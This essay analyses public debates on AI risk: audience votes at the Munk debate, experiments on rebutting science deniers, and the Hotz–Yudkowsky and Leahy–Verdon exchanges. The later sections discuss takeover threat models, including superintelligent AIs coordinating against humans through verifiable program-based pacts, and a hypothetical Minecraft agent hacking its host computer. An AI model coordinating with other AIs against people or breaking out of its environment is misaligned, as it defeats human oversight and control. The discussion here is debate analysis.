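|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in one direction only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 640 |
| Each side lost 9 per cent of its supporters | 60 | 30 | 90 | 640 |
| Heavy movement both ways | 230 | 200 | 430 | 640 |

Between 3 and 69 per cent of the audience could have switched sides. The figure would be 69 per cent if the 33 per cent who opposed the motion all came to support it and another 36 per cent moved the other way. That is implausible, but the totals don't rule it out. The organisers could show how many people switched by publishing the number who gave each combination of answers before and after the debate.

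The second row matters most for judging who won. Both sides lose the same fraction of their supporters, so neither has been more persuasive, but the motion loses three points because it started with twice as many supporters. A side that begins with a large majority will tend to lose a contest scored by swing whenever a small share of each side switches for any reason, even a careless click on a form. AI safety advocates who expect a friendly audience should know this before they agree to such a vote.

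The emailed ballot could have produced the result without anyone changing their mind. If half of the motion's supporters and 57 per cent of its opponents answered the email, the returned votes would split 64 to 36. That difference is small, and people who thought their side had won might well have been keener to answer. Chance adds more uncertainty, because if 500 people chosen at random had replied, the margin of error would have been about four points, larger than the shift.

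A control group would help with some of this. Similar people would vote twice, two hours apart, but watch something else in between. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

Comparison with the organiser's other debates is a weak substitute, but it is somewhat informative. Munk audiences moved 28 points in 2013 on whether men are obsolete and 22 points in 2016 on whether to welcome refugees, so a paying Toronto audience can change its mind and the format can register the change. But in 14 of the 32 debates with a published swing between 2008 and May 2026, the audience moved three points or less. The AI result is therefore fairly typical and does not suggest that people are unusually stubborn about AI.

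A ballot with an undecided option can also show more. Vice's *how to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes an earlier debate that offered one, on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Support for the motion rose from 30 to 59 per cent, while opposition fell 11 points, from 41 to 30, and the undecided share fell 18 points, from 29 to 11. Online viewers voted too, so the people who voted before the debate may not have been the same as those who voted after it, and distrusting promises is a much milder position than fearing extinction. Still, the results separate undecided voters from opponents. The Munk ballot made everyone pick a side, so nobody can tell how many of the 67 per cent had barely formed a view.

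The 92 per cent who said they might change their minds are a poor substitute for that missing number, because most people like to think of themselves as open-minded and can easily say they are. The audience had also paid to spend an evening on the subject, so it poorly represents people who have never thought about AI risk and might first encounter it through an e/acc post.

Neither Bengio and Tegmark nor their opponents won over a large share of the audience on balance. About two-thirds of those who voted still called AI an existential threat after an hour and a half of debate with two capable critics. One could fairly call that a defeat under the rules but a reasonable outcome for AI safety, particularly since clips and podcasts carried the exchange to many people who never voted.

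### LeCun and Mitchell are not e/acc

Neither opponent of the motion is an effective accelerationist, and only LeCun is an accelerationist in the wider sense. He argued that caution has drawbacks and that AI development should be open-source, and an e/acc supporter could have said much of what he said about good actors with better AI. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, which many people who want stricter regulation also believe. A listener who moved towards her view has not become more favourable to building AI as fast as possible. The motion was about whether AI poses a threat, and a person can believe it does and still prefer a race to a pause.

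The Munk Debate does not test the argument that debating gives opponents legitimacy, since LeCun was already respectable. It is also weak evidence about opponents who rely on mockery. Mitchell's attacks were sharp by academic standards, and von Wendt thought they had hurt her reputation while helping LeCun's. A reader disagreed and thought audiences like confidence. Neither had evidence beyond their impressions. The debate is most informative about other moderated debates with credentialled opponents, such as LeCun or perhaps Andreessen, and much less informative about arguments with anonymous accounts.

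### Experiments on replying to science deniers

The controlled evidence comes from a different subject. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reported six online experiments with 1,773 participants in total, five about vaccination and one about action on climate change. The smallest had 112 participants, all students at the University of Erfurt, and the largest had 921. Two samples matched the German population by age, sex and education, and two consisted of American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

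Participants first said how they felt about, for example, a vaccine against an invented disease, and how likely they would be to get it. Then they heard or read an interview with a "Mr Miller", who opposed the vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of what came next:

- nobody replied to Mr Miller;
- an advocate for science replied with facts about the vaccine;
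- the advocate exposed the rhetorical technique Mr Miller was using;
- the advocate did both.

Afterwards participants answered the questions again. An example from the study shows the difference between the second and third versions. Mr Miller says that nobody should take a vaccine that is not 100 per cent safe. A factual reply describes the vaccine's safety record and how laboratories check each batch. A reply to the technique points out that he has set an impossible standard, since no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin.

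Schmid and Betsch pooled the six experiments and reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. In the first row, a negative number means people became less favourable to what science recommends. In the other rows, a positive number means the reply reduced the damage. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

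| Comparison | Attitude | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, against before | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.17) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) |
| Some reply, against no reply | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |
| Facts in the reply, against none | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Technique exposed, against not exposed | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
| Facts and technique together, against either alone | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

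The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 means that the average person who heard a reply was less swayed by the denier than about 69 per cent of those who heard none. Either kind of reply helped, and Schmid and Betsch found no good evidence that using both was better than using one. A debater with little time can therefore choose whichever reply is easier to make well.

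The individual experiments had more mixed results than the pooled figures suggest. In the second, with 164 people, the denier reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more when no advocate was present, but the advocate's absence made no detectable difference to their attitude. Replying with facts had no detectable benefit for either. In the climate experiment, the denier lowered people's attitudes but not their intention to act. Exposing a denier's technique seems to help, but it is unclear how. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence in the first two experiments that it made the denier seem less convincing or the advocate more so.

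They had worried that replies might backfire with hostile listeners, but found no sign of it. The denier more easily swayed American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, but exposing his technique helped conservatives more than liberals. These exploratory comparisons deserve less weight than the main results, but they count against the idea that answering only hardens the other side's supporters.

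### When refusing cancels the event

The experiments are good evidence that an advocate should answer an accelerationist whom the audience will hear anyway, but not that an advocate should accept every invitation. In every version, participants heard Mr Miller, and on average they came away worse for it. If an advocate's refusal would stop the event, the audience would not hear the accelerationist and there would be no harm to undo.

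A simple calculation combines the two cases. Suppose an unanswered speaker does harm *D*, a good reply reduces that harm to *R*, and the event has a chance *q* of going ahead without a reply if the advocate refuses. The expected harm is *qD* if the advocate refuses and *R* if they accept, so they should refuse when *q* is less than *R*/*D*. If a reply removes half of the harm, refusing is better when the event would probably be cancelled. If a reply removes all of it, refusing cannot reduce the expected harm.

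For a well-known accelerationist, *q* is usually close to 1. Verdon's interview with Fridman, for example, needed no safety advocate. But a two-sided debate needs a second speaker, so the host may drop the event if the advocate declines. The host may instead find a worse replacement. The experiments leave out this possibility, but it could easily happen in debates on AI.

Schmid and Betsch also recruited everyone in advance, so their experiments could not measure whether a debate draws a larger audience. A famous advocate who accepts a debate may bring thousands of listeners who would otherwise never have heard the accelerationist, which counts against debating. The results do include any respectability that the reply gave Mr Miller, and replying still worked better than not replying. But the advocate was an unknown "Mr Smith" with little prestige to lend. This is therefore more reassuring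 about sending a capable unknown, such as the student in jeans Yudkowsky suggested, than about sending Bengio.

Schmid and Betsch called facing deniers "only one building block" in the effort against misinformation, in a passage that Jesse Singal quotes in his article for the British Psychological Society. They pointed to teaching people beforehand to recognise false claims as another. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, the World Health Organization's European office tells advocates to rebut vaccine deniers with facts or by exposing their techniques, but to avoid giving them centre stage.

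### Tone, memes and false balance

In the third experiment, Schmid and Betsch changed the last line of the reply that exposed the technique, so that the advocate ended by calling Mr Miller's claims "not tenable". This reply worked less well than it had before, and readers judged the advocate's character more harshly than in the other versions with a reply. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the line sounded too dismissive and removed it from later experiments. They had not set out to test this, so it is at most a hint that advocates would do better not to sound dismissive of accelerationists.

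However, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, a later study of social media (2023), found that a hostile rebuttal persuades about as well as a polite one. If so, an advocate who loses patience with the Jezos account is about as persuasive as one who stays polite, though politeness may help in other ways, such as getting the advocate invited back. Jokes may be riskier, since *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (2025) concludes that replying to a denier's meme with another meme may be counter-productive. This may also apply to advocates who answer e/acc's memes with their own, although the memes in the study were about science denial.

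*Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, a randomised trial from 2025, cites the rule of thumb in crisis communication that any response is better than none. It also notes that there is limited evidence on what users should write in the comments under a video that makes false claims about science.

Organisers can also help when a debate with one speaker per side would misrepresent expert opinion. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, studied ways to correct this, such as inviting more speakers for the consensus or warning the audience beforehand. They note earlier findings that warnings are both more effective and more likely to backfire with people who care a lot about a subject. Experts have no consensus on AI risk, so an organiser would not know how much weight to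 give each side.

### From vaccines to AI

That lack of consensus is the main reason to be cautious about applying the experiments to debates with accelerationists. The advocate in the study had the facts on his side, so the researchers could score any movement towards the denier as damage. In a debate about AI risk, a listener who moves towards the accelerationist may have been misled or may have heard a better argument, and the vote count does not show which.

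The techniques only partly carry over to debates about AI. Schmid and Betsch list five: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, misrepresentation or false logic, and selective use of evidence. An accelerationist who refuses any precaution until someone proves that AI will cause a catastrophe sets an impossible expectation, and an advocate can say so. But an accelerationist can make the same complaint about an advocate who wants proof that a system is safe before anyone builds it, which is nearly what Mr Miller asked of the vaccine. The advocate then has to argue that extinction, unlike a rare side effect, is final, and naming the opponent's technique does not replace that argument.

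The order of speaking also favoured the advocate. Mr Miller made his case once, the advocate replied, and the discussion ended, so Mr Miller had no chance to change the subject, dispute the safety record or raise several new objections. The critics of creationism who gave up on open-ended debates complained about these tactics. An advocate who wants conditions closer to those in the experiments could ask for a narrow motion and the last word, but would probably get only the narrow motion.

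## George Hotz against Eliezer Yudkowsky, August 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky and George Hotz debated live on Twitter and YouTube for about 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, with no motion and no vote. The moderator, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, announced the subject as "AI safety and related topics" and promised to "mostly stay out of the way", according to the transcript excerpt in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). Hotz raised challenges and Yudkowsky answered them.

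### How far Hotz was an accelerationist

Hotz became famous at 17 for unlocking the original iPhone and then won large sums in hacking contests, according to his 2016 USENIX speaker biography. He founded Comma.ai, a self-driving company, and by 2023 was also running tiny corp, which writes software for running neural networks on any hardware. Yudkowsky had been writing about AI risk for most of Hotz's adult life. In 2006 he and Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, which The New Atlantis calls the predecessor of LessWrong.

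Hotz is an accelerationist in the wider sense, since he argues against slowing AI down, though he did not call himself one in his post about the debate. His reasons are unusual. In a June 2023 interview (*Transcript for George Hotz*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. Hotz answered, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." He soon softened this, saying that AI would destroy society as people know it but that some humans would survive and rebuild. He expected the damage to come from people using AI against one another, and called the idea of a machine rebelling by itself "sci-fi B movie garbage".

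Hotz wanted to give powerful AI to everybody because he feared a small group controlling it more than he feared wide access. He told Fridman that he could respect someone who thought nobody should have such systems, but not someone who would reserve them for trusted authorities. His position differs from e/acc's claims about thermodynamics, so an advocate who read *Notes* to prepare for Hotz would have prepared for the wrong arguments.

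### The argument about speed

Hotz began by conceding that an AI could improve itself. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he denied that an AI with only a server farm could quickly become powerful enough to kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots. He considered "foom", the AI safety term for such a sudden rise, an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

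Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on AI improving quickly. He said a large enough gap between AI and humans would be fatal however long it took to open, and he thought the endpoint was much easier to predict than the date. Hotz kept returning to the date, arguing that politicians would reasonably want to know whether superintelligence was one year or a thousand years away before they acted, and that a slow rise would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at the second point because he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect them to solve it.

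Hotz made his case for a slow rise more precisely in a post the next day. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power and all human brains had 160,000, a gap of about 16 doublings. If machine computing power doubles every four years, as he assumed, the gap closes in about 65 years. If it doubles every year, the gap closes in 16. The debate never got to the doubling time, which both men could have argued about. The comparison also depends on machines and people making equally good use of their computing power, which Yudkowsky disputed on stage when he said that humans combine their brainpower poorly.

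They illustrated that point with chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, however much it practised, could beat Stockfish 15, a chess program. He then compared humans to planets, AIs that could help them to moons, and AIs that would work together against them to suns, and said that no number of moons and planets outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the machines would form one side, given that humans fight wars with each other.

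### Wandering among metaphors

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI, took timed notes on the debate. He thought it went quite well for about the first half, then got steadily worse as Hotz moved into questions he had not had a chance to prepare for, above all whether AIs would cooperate with each other. He also complained that such discussions tend to wander among 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points, repeating moves that are worth making once. Hotz would raise a standard objection, Yudkowsky would give his standard answer, and Hotz would change the subject, sometimes when he could have pressed a weakness in the answer.

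In the exchange about diamond robots, Hotz said that finding a working design was a hard search problem, Yudkowsky kept asking why a superintelligence could not solve it, and Hotz kept answering that it couldn't. They also failed to settle a dispute about the brain's energy use. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, and Hotz claimed that the brain runs close to it. Yudkowsky said the brain runs about a million times above the limit. One reader on LessWrong later took Hotz's estimate of the brain's computing speed, assumed a power consumption of 20 watts, and arrived at a factor of about ten thousand. That calculation takes a few minutes on paper, but the two could not do it while trading figures aloud. Hotz repeated his claim in his post the day after the debate.

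Daniel Miessler, who writes a technology blog, enjoyed the debate but was frustrated for much the same reason. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023), he wrote that he thought the speakers kept restating their positions. He wanted them to find one disagreement, state their positions on it, hear a rebuttal, and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. A moderator could enforce this procedure, but Patel had promised to stay out of the way.

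### One broken link

Mowshowitz thought Hotz was arguing as if refuting any one step in Yudkowsky's story would show that people were safe. That holds only if there is no other route to catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent, and refuting any step reduces it to zero. But if there are three independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 70 per cent, and refuting a step on one route only lowers it to about 55 per cent.

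Yudkowsky argued that AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes, and he said explicitly that foom (rapid, recursive self-improvement) was only one of them. Hotz nevertheless said several times that they agreed there would be no foom. Each time, Yudkowsky replied that he disagreed but that his argument did not depend on it.

LessWrong readers argued about what this means for advocates. One thought that an advocate who lays out every technical step takes on a huge burden of proof, while the opponent only has to nitpick and cause confusion. The reader compared this to explaining general relativity to a new audience while someone interrupts, and advised making a short general case, mentioning what experts think, and leaving the opponent to raise the technicalities. Another replied that disproving one step does refute the extreme scenario, in which AI improves itself rapidly and kills nearly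 everyone, though it doesn't rule out milder dangers. Both could be right. Arguing for one vivid scenario invites the opponent to attack a single step, but a general case may sound vague to listeners who want to know how AI would kill people.

Yudkowsky tried to manage this by leaving out ideas his listeners would find hard to believe. For example, he said he no longer talked about AIs rewriting their own code because he did not need the idea. But he strongly defended the claim that superintelligent AIs would cooperate with each other and not with humans, which Mowshowitz thought was just as hard to believe and just as unnecessary.

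### The prisoner's dilemma

Hotz attacked that claim with a standard problem from game theory. Suppose two AIs, A and B, could agree to divide the solar system's resources. Each can cooperate by keeping the agreement, or defect by breaking it and attacking. They choose once, at the same time. In the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are only an example, but their order creates the problem.

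| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Hotz argued that superintelligent AIs would be stuck in the same way and would fight each other instead of uniting against humans.

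The problem changes if each AI can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose A submits a program to make its choice, and the program cooperates only if B's program is identical. If B submits the same program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable.

That program is fragile, since a single different character in B's copy would end the cooperation. A better one cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs look as though they would wait for each other forever, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets them out of the loop:

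1. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it.
2. Each would then cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true.
3. The programs can follow this reasoning themselves, and so can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. Löb's theorem states that a formal system which can prove such a statement about a claim can also prove the claim.
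5. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds it and cooperates.

No such proof exists against a program that always defects, so the careful program defects too. Hotz acknowledged in his post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had shown that programs of this kind, which its researchers call modal agents, can cooperate. Yudkowsky said on stage that AIs would have strong reasons to find a solution and would be clever enough to do it. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky did not mention the existing results, so listeners heard a prediction without the worked example he could have given.

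In his post, Hotz replied that he did not see how any practical AI could prove such things about another one, especially if both were huge tables of numbers that nobody can interpret, as he expected them to remain. He also said he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with. He was "99% sure this is impossible" for two complex systems with limited time.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that the AIs need not reveal their own workings. Each could write a small, readable program to negotiate for it, and a neutral system could run the two programs and announce only the result. That answers the worry about secrets and much of the worry about uninterpretable systems. Other readers raised a harder objection. AI A can read the program that AI B hands over, but cannot tell whether B is really running it or will keep to the result, so B could submit an honest negotiator and attack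 anyway.

Readers suggested that chips could contain a sealed component that reports which program is running, as phones already use sealed hardware to prove their identity. They also suggested that A could send B code that takes 10 seconds on a genuine chip and 20 on the fastest known simulation of one, and time the reply. The first method needs a manufacturer that both sides trust, and the second needs A to know exactly what hardware B has. Neither would reveal what B was running on a hidden machine.

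Hotz therefore had a good practical objection to a result that holds in theory, but his 99 per cent is still hard to justify. AIs sharing a solar system would deal with each other repeatedly, and the threat of retaliation can keep two parties honest without proofs, as it does between firms that trade every month. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's post, adds that AIs might negotiate better than humans even if they could never make an unbreakable pact.

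### Whether they found the crux

Late in the debate, Hotz said that cooperation between AIs was the whole crux. The next day he wrote, "I'm so glad we reached an empirical point of disagreement." The two had spent most of an hour and a half on metaphors, so ending with a question narrow enough for other people to work on was an achievement. The question is only loosely empirical, because researchers can test smaller programs but nobody can observe how superintelligent AIs behave.

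However, this was not a true crux for Yudkowsky, because resolving it would not have changed his conclusion. He closed by comparing schemes for playing AIs off against each other to designs for perpetual motion machines, which grow so complicated that the inventor loses sight of a simple reason they fail. He argued that none of the AIs would want humans to survive, so humans would lose whether or not the AIs cooperated. Near the end, Patel asked Hotz why any of his argument would save us even if it were true, and Hotz had no good answer. Earlier, Patel had asked why an AI that took the other planets first would not come for people later, and Hotz said that this would be slow and a problem for future generations.

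It may not have been Hotz's crux either. He had told Fridman that his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to the rationalists' "repeated misunderstanding of political power", and that he was much less scared of a future in which everyone had AI than of one in which a small group did. The issue came up 16 minutes into the debate, when Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted international control of AI chips. Both men agreed that an international body with that power sounded terrifying, then moved on. Hotz respects people who think nobody should have the technology, so a longer exchange might have shown whether he would accept a ban that applied to everyone, including governments.

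Some LessWrong readers wondered about Hotz's motives. One guessed that he wanted to test the reasoning of AI safety advocates while still fighting for the other side. Another shared a tweet claiming that Hotz had said on a live stream that the real reason the pessimists would not win is that God exists, and that he would not bring this up in the debate. The reader who shared it was unsure whether it was serious. If Hotz did mean it, no argument about game theory could have changed his mind.

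### Whose mind changed

Neither debater showed any sign of changing his mind. Hotz held to his main positions the next day, and ended by writing that an economy doubling every two years "doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* doubts that the debate shifted Hotz's views much, and says its writer learned nothing from him that changed their own. Miessler thought Hotz had lost, partly because he could not work out what Hotz's argument was, and found Yudkowsky's case compelling and frightening. But he thought Yudkowsky underrated how rarely anyone succeeds at something difficult on the first try, and that people might therefore have some loud early failures to learn from.

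The clearest recorded change of mind favoured Hotz. A LessWrong reader who had expected human-level AI within one to three years came away expecting it in closer to ten, and was agreeing with Hotz by the end. The argument that persuaded this reader came after the first hour, when Mowshowitz thought the debate had deteriorated. One comment is very weak evidence about a large audience, but it is a reason to distrust expert viewers who judge a debate by how tidy the arguments were.

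There was no poll, so nobody knows how many viewers were undecided. Glasp lists 202,000 views for the video, a count that includes people who left after a minute. Patel skipped the introductions, saying viewers already knew who both men were, which suggests they had followed at least one of them for some time. Hotz's followers may still have been worth reaching. Many were probably programmers who had heard of Yudkowsky mainly through jokes about him, and the debate let them hear someone they respected question him for an hour and a half.

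## Connor Leahy against Guillaume Verdon, early 2024

Unlike Hotz, Guillaume Verdon speaks for e/acc. He had promised to debate an AI safety advocate, and in early 2024 he debated Connor Leahy. Before running Conjecture, which works on aligning AI with human values, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that released language models for anyone to use.

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* was released on 3 February 2024 and runs for about three hours. The podcast billed Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer" and Verdon as Beff Jezos, his pseudonym. There was no audience vote. The fullest reactions come from LessWrong, where most readers already shared Leahy's worry. The people who responded there disagree about almost everything except one sentence of Leahy's.

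### How the time went

The host mostly left the two men to argue, so Leahy set the course for most of the first two hours and used them to find out what Verdon valued. Mowshowitz, who had also taken notes on the Hotz debate, thought the host's approach made the debate fair and that he intervened well when he did. Another viewer thought he should have stepped in more. The chapter times that Machine Learning Street Talk published with the video show how long each subject took.

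| Subject | Minutes, roughly |
|---|---|
| Which technologies to ban, with leaded petrol and a doomsday device as examples | 30 |
| Dangerous aliens and tolerance for risk | 5 |
| Growth, values and morality | 38 |
| AI in general | 5 |
| War, fighter-jet designs, offence and defence | 21 |
| What Leahy would do | 7 |
| Institutions, competition and regulation | 42 |
| Existential risk and planning for the future | 9 |

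The two chapters named after AI and existential risk take up 14 of about 157 minutes. Both men also mentioned AI elsewhere, so the table understates its share, but someone who wanted to learn why AI might be dangerous had to wait a long time.

### The questions about banned technology

Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon took 10 to 20 minutes, by different counts, to answer that it was possible. Leahy then moved to an extreme case. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, an event that knocked one spot into the lower state would start a bubble that spread at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Leahy asked what people should do if somebody invented a device that could set this off, and whether they should keep it secret. Verdon responded with a hypothetical about dangerous aliens.

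Later Leahy asked whether the designs for the F-16 fighter should be open to everyone. He said he was only probing Verdon's intuitions, then asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open too.

After the debate, Leahy explained why he argues this way. Someone may defend the open release of advanced AI because they doubt it is very dangerous, or because they think it should be open however dangerous it is. Leahy said that more than one of his opponents had taken the second view, and evidence about danger could not change their conclusion. So he first asks opponents whether they would oppose open release if advanced AI were very dangerous. If they say no, the dispute is about openness. If they say yes, the danger is a crux and the two sides can argue about it.

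People often hear a hypothetical question about X as a claim that X is true, and reply that it isn't. Leahy compared this to an internet joke in which prisoners are asked how they would feel if they had skipped breakfast, and protest that they ate it. He also admitted that asking such questions can use up the whole debate if the other person needs 20 minutes to say yes or no.

Leahy's reasoning is sound, and his is the most deliberate attempt to find a crux in any of the debates so far. But he designed it for his opponent, and the uncommitted audience may need something different. A listener who already agrees that a very dangerous technology should be banned learns nothing from two hours spent getting Verdon to agree, and is waiting for evidence that AI is such a technology. Verdon also had a reason to be slow to agree, since Leahy turned each answer into a premise for the next question.

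### Whether growth is good in itself

The longest examination of Verdon's values concerned growth. Leahy took growth as Verdon's definition of the good and asked what would follow if someone pursued it without limit. When Verdon asked why Leahy's own values were not about growth, Leahy said he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon replied that people like friendship because evolution put the preference there. Leahy told him he was confusing "is" with "ought", meaning he was treating a fact about the world as if it settled what people should value.

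A LessWrong writer thought Leahy was using a fashionable phrase to discredit a reasonable remark. Leahy's charge was fair if Verdon meant that people should value growth because growth produced their other values, but not if he was only explaining where the preference came from. A commenter who agreed with Leahy said he should have explained the mistake on the spot, because viewers would otherwise miss it when Verdon moved on.

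About an hour and a half in, Leahy remarked that e/acc was apparently not about maximising entropy. Verdon said it was about maximising free energy, the energy available to do work. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to destroy the vacuum. The LessWrong writer called this bad faith, since nobody wants that. Another reader, who thought Leahy had performed very poorly overall, defended the question. Verdon presents his views as consequences of physics, and often cites the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Under this theorem, a process that produces entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, is *e* to the power σ times as likely as its reverse, or about 22,000 times for σ = 10. The formula doesn't exclude outcomes that a reasonable person would, so the reader thought it fair to ask Verdon about the worst one.

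The reader also thought Verdon had misspoken. Thermodynamic processes use up free energy, so to match his own writings he should have talked about maximising the rate at which it dissipates. Another commenter asked how anyone could harness the energy released by a decaying vacuum. The commenters corrected the physics better than the two men had on the recording.

The writer complained more broadly that Leahy's method could defeat any goal. For example, someone who wants to stop AI progress could be told to welcome human extinction, since that would stop it. A commenter answered that stopping AI is only a means, and probably a temporary one, while Verdon had offered growth as the thing that makes anything good. Pushing a goal to its limit is a fair test of whether someone really holds it if the goal is a final value, but proves little if it is a means. The commenter recalled Leahy's jibe about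 a "Fisher-Price Nick Land", which refers to the toy maker and an accelerationist philosopher. According to the commenter, Land accepts that the death of all humans would be good, while Verdon would not consider where his own premise led.

Mowshowitz noticed that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not his only final values. That admission was the most useful result of Leahy's questions. It lets Verdon avoid the absurd conclusion about the vacuum, but it also means that he cannot decide what to build from physics alone. He has to weigh growth against other things, as everybody else does, and for that he needs some estimate of the danger.

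### Rolling the dice

About two hours and forty minutes in, Leahy argued directly that if people keep rolling dice and never plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". He did not claim to know which technology would go wrong or when.

The arithmetic supports Leahy as long as the risk stays constant. If every powerful new technology has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving 100 of them is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1 per cent. But if people learn to make each new technology safer, so that the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the chance of surviving an unlimited number is about 98 per cent. Leahy's argument therefore supports reducing the risk from each technology, which could mean better institutions as well as slower development.

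Leahy had earlier put the same idea more abstractly, saying that the world is not ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one participant over a long time matches the average over many participants. This is not true of gambles that can ruin the player. If a bet doubles a player's money nine times out of ten and otherwise takes all of it, players gain 80 per cent a round on average. After 50 rounds, the average holding among a huge crowd of players is trillions of times the original stake, but only about one player in 200 has anything left. Humanity is a single player, so a high average return is no comfort if one possible outcome is losing everything.

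The commenter who defended Leahy said that Leahy had been making this argument all along, and connected it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which inventing things is like drawing marbles from an urn. Most marbles so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black and destroy whoever draws it. The device that destroys the vacuum is a black marble by definition. Leahy had also said that he cared about the stewardship of technology in general, and that AI was only the most pressing example. He said that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

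Listeners who had read Bostrom could recognise the argument in the earlier examples, half an hour into the recording, while others heard it only later. The LessWrong writer, who knew the marble analogy, objected that Leahy had assumed what he needed to prove. Both sides agree that the world should not be destroyed, but they disagree about whether AI would destroy it.

Another reader put the accelerationist reply more clearly than Verdon had, arguing that nobody has drawn a black marble since the industrial revolution began, that technology has been good on balance, and that anyone who believes in black marbles should show that they exist. The same reader added that the good came partly from governments stopping mine owners from keeping all the gains while miners lost limbs. The safety record is real but limited evidence. A constant extinction risk of 1.5 per cent a year would leave only about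 a 5 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, so the record counts against a risk that high. But a risk of 0.3 per cent a year would leave a 55 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, which fits the record, and only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Neither figure applies to a technology that nobody has built before.

The reader also suggested recognising a black marble by whether attack is far cheaper than defence. A machine gun fails this test, because a government can own a hundred for every one a private person owns. An engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills might pass, since making it could be cheap and treating each patient is expensive. Debating whether AI is more like the gun or the virus would have focused the discussion on AI.

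### When is the right time?

The two men came closest to that debate near the end. Leahy said that civilisation would fail if it did not improve its policies and institutions. Verdon agreed that people should improve them, but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon said only that it wasn't now, and Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan.

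The question was a good one because Verdon had just accepted the principle and disputed only the date. An answer would have given both men something to watch for. The LessWrong writer later offered one, saying it would be a reason to slow down if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. The writer compared worrying any earlier to planning for overpopulation on Mars.

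Leahy's defender thought that comparison was old and bad. The defender argued that if astronomers gave a large comet a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 100 years, people would not wait to act until it was about to land, and expected AI to arrive much sooner. Another reader used the comparison to argue for caution, saying that Mars currently can't support anyone, so even one settler would overpopulate it, and that humanity is sending everyone there without checking for oxygen.

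The writer replied that the Mars line had been an analogy for a position rather than an argument for it. The writer thought AI would improve gradually, leaving plenty of time to stop when necessary. That was the disputed point, and Hotz had pressed Yudkowsky on almost the same one. Leahy and Verdon got to it after more than two and a half hours, spent a few minutes on it, and moved on to rockets and Neanderthals.

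### Three viewers

The LessWrong writer was as uncommitted as anyone who left a record of their reaction to the debate. They placed themselves between the two camps, somewhat nearer to e/acc in practice because they thought danger from AI was possible but distant. They had hoped to hear good arguments, preferably new ones, against developing AI at full speed. The debate did not change their view of the risk, but it lowered their opinion of Leahy. They thought both men had performed badly and suspected that Verdon had come in good faith without a plan. They accused Leahy of trying to win by making Verdon look evil and hypocritical, called his behaviour "seriously embarrassing to the AI safety movement", and became more sceptical of people who treat him as an authority.

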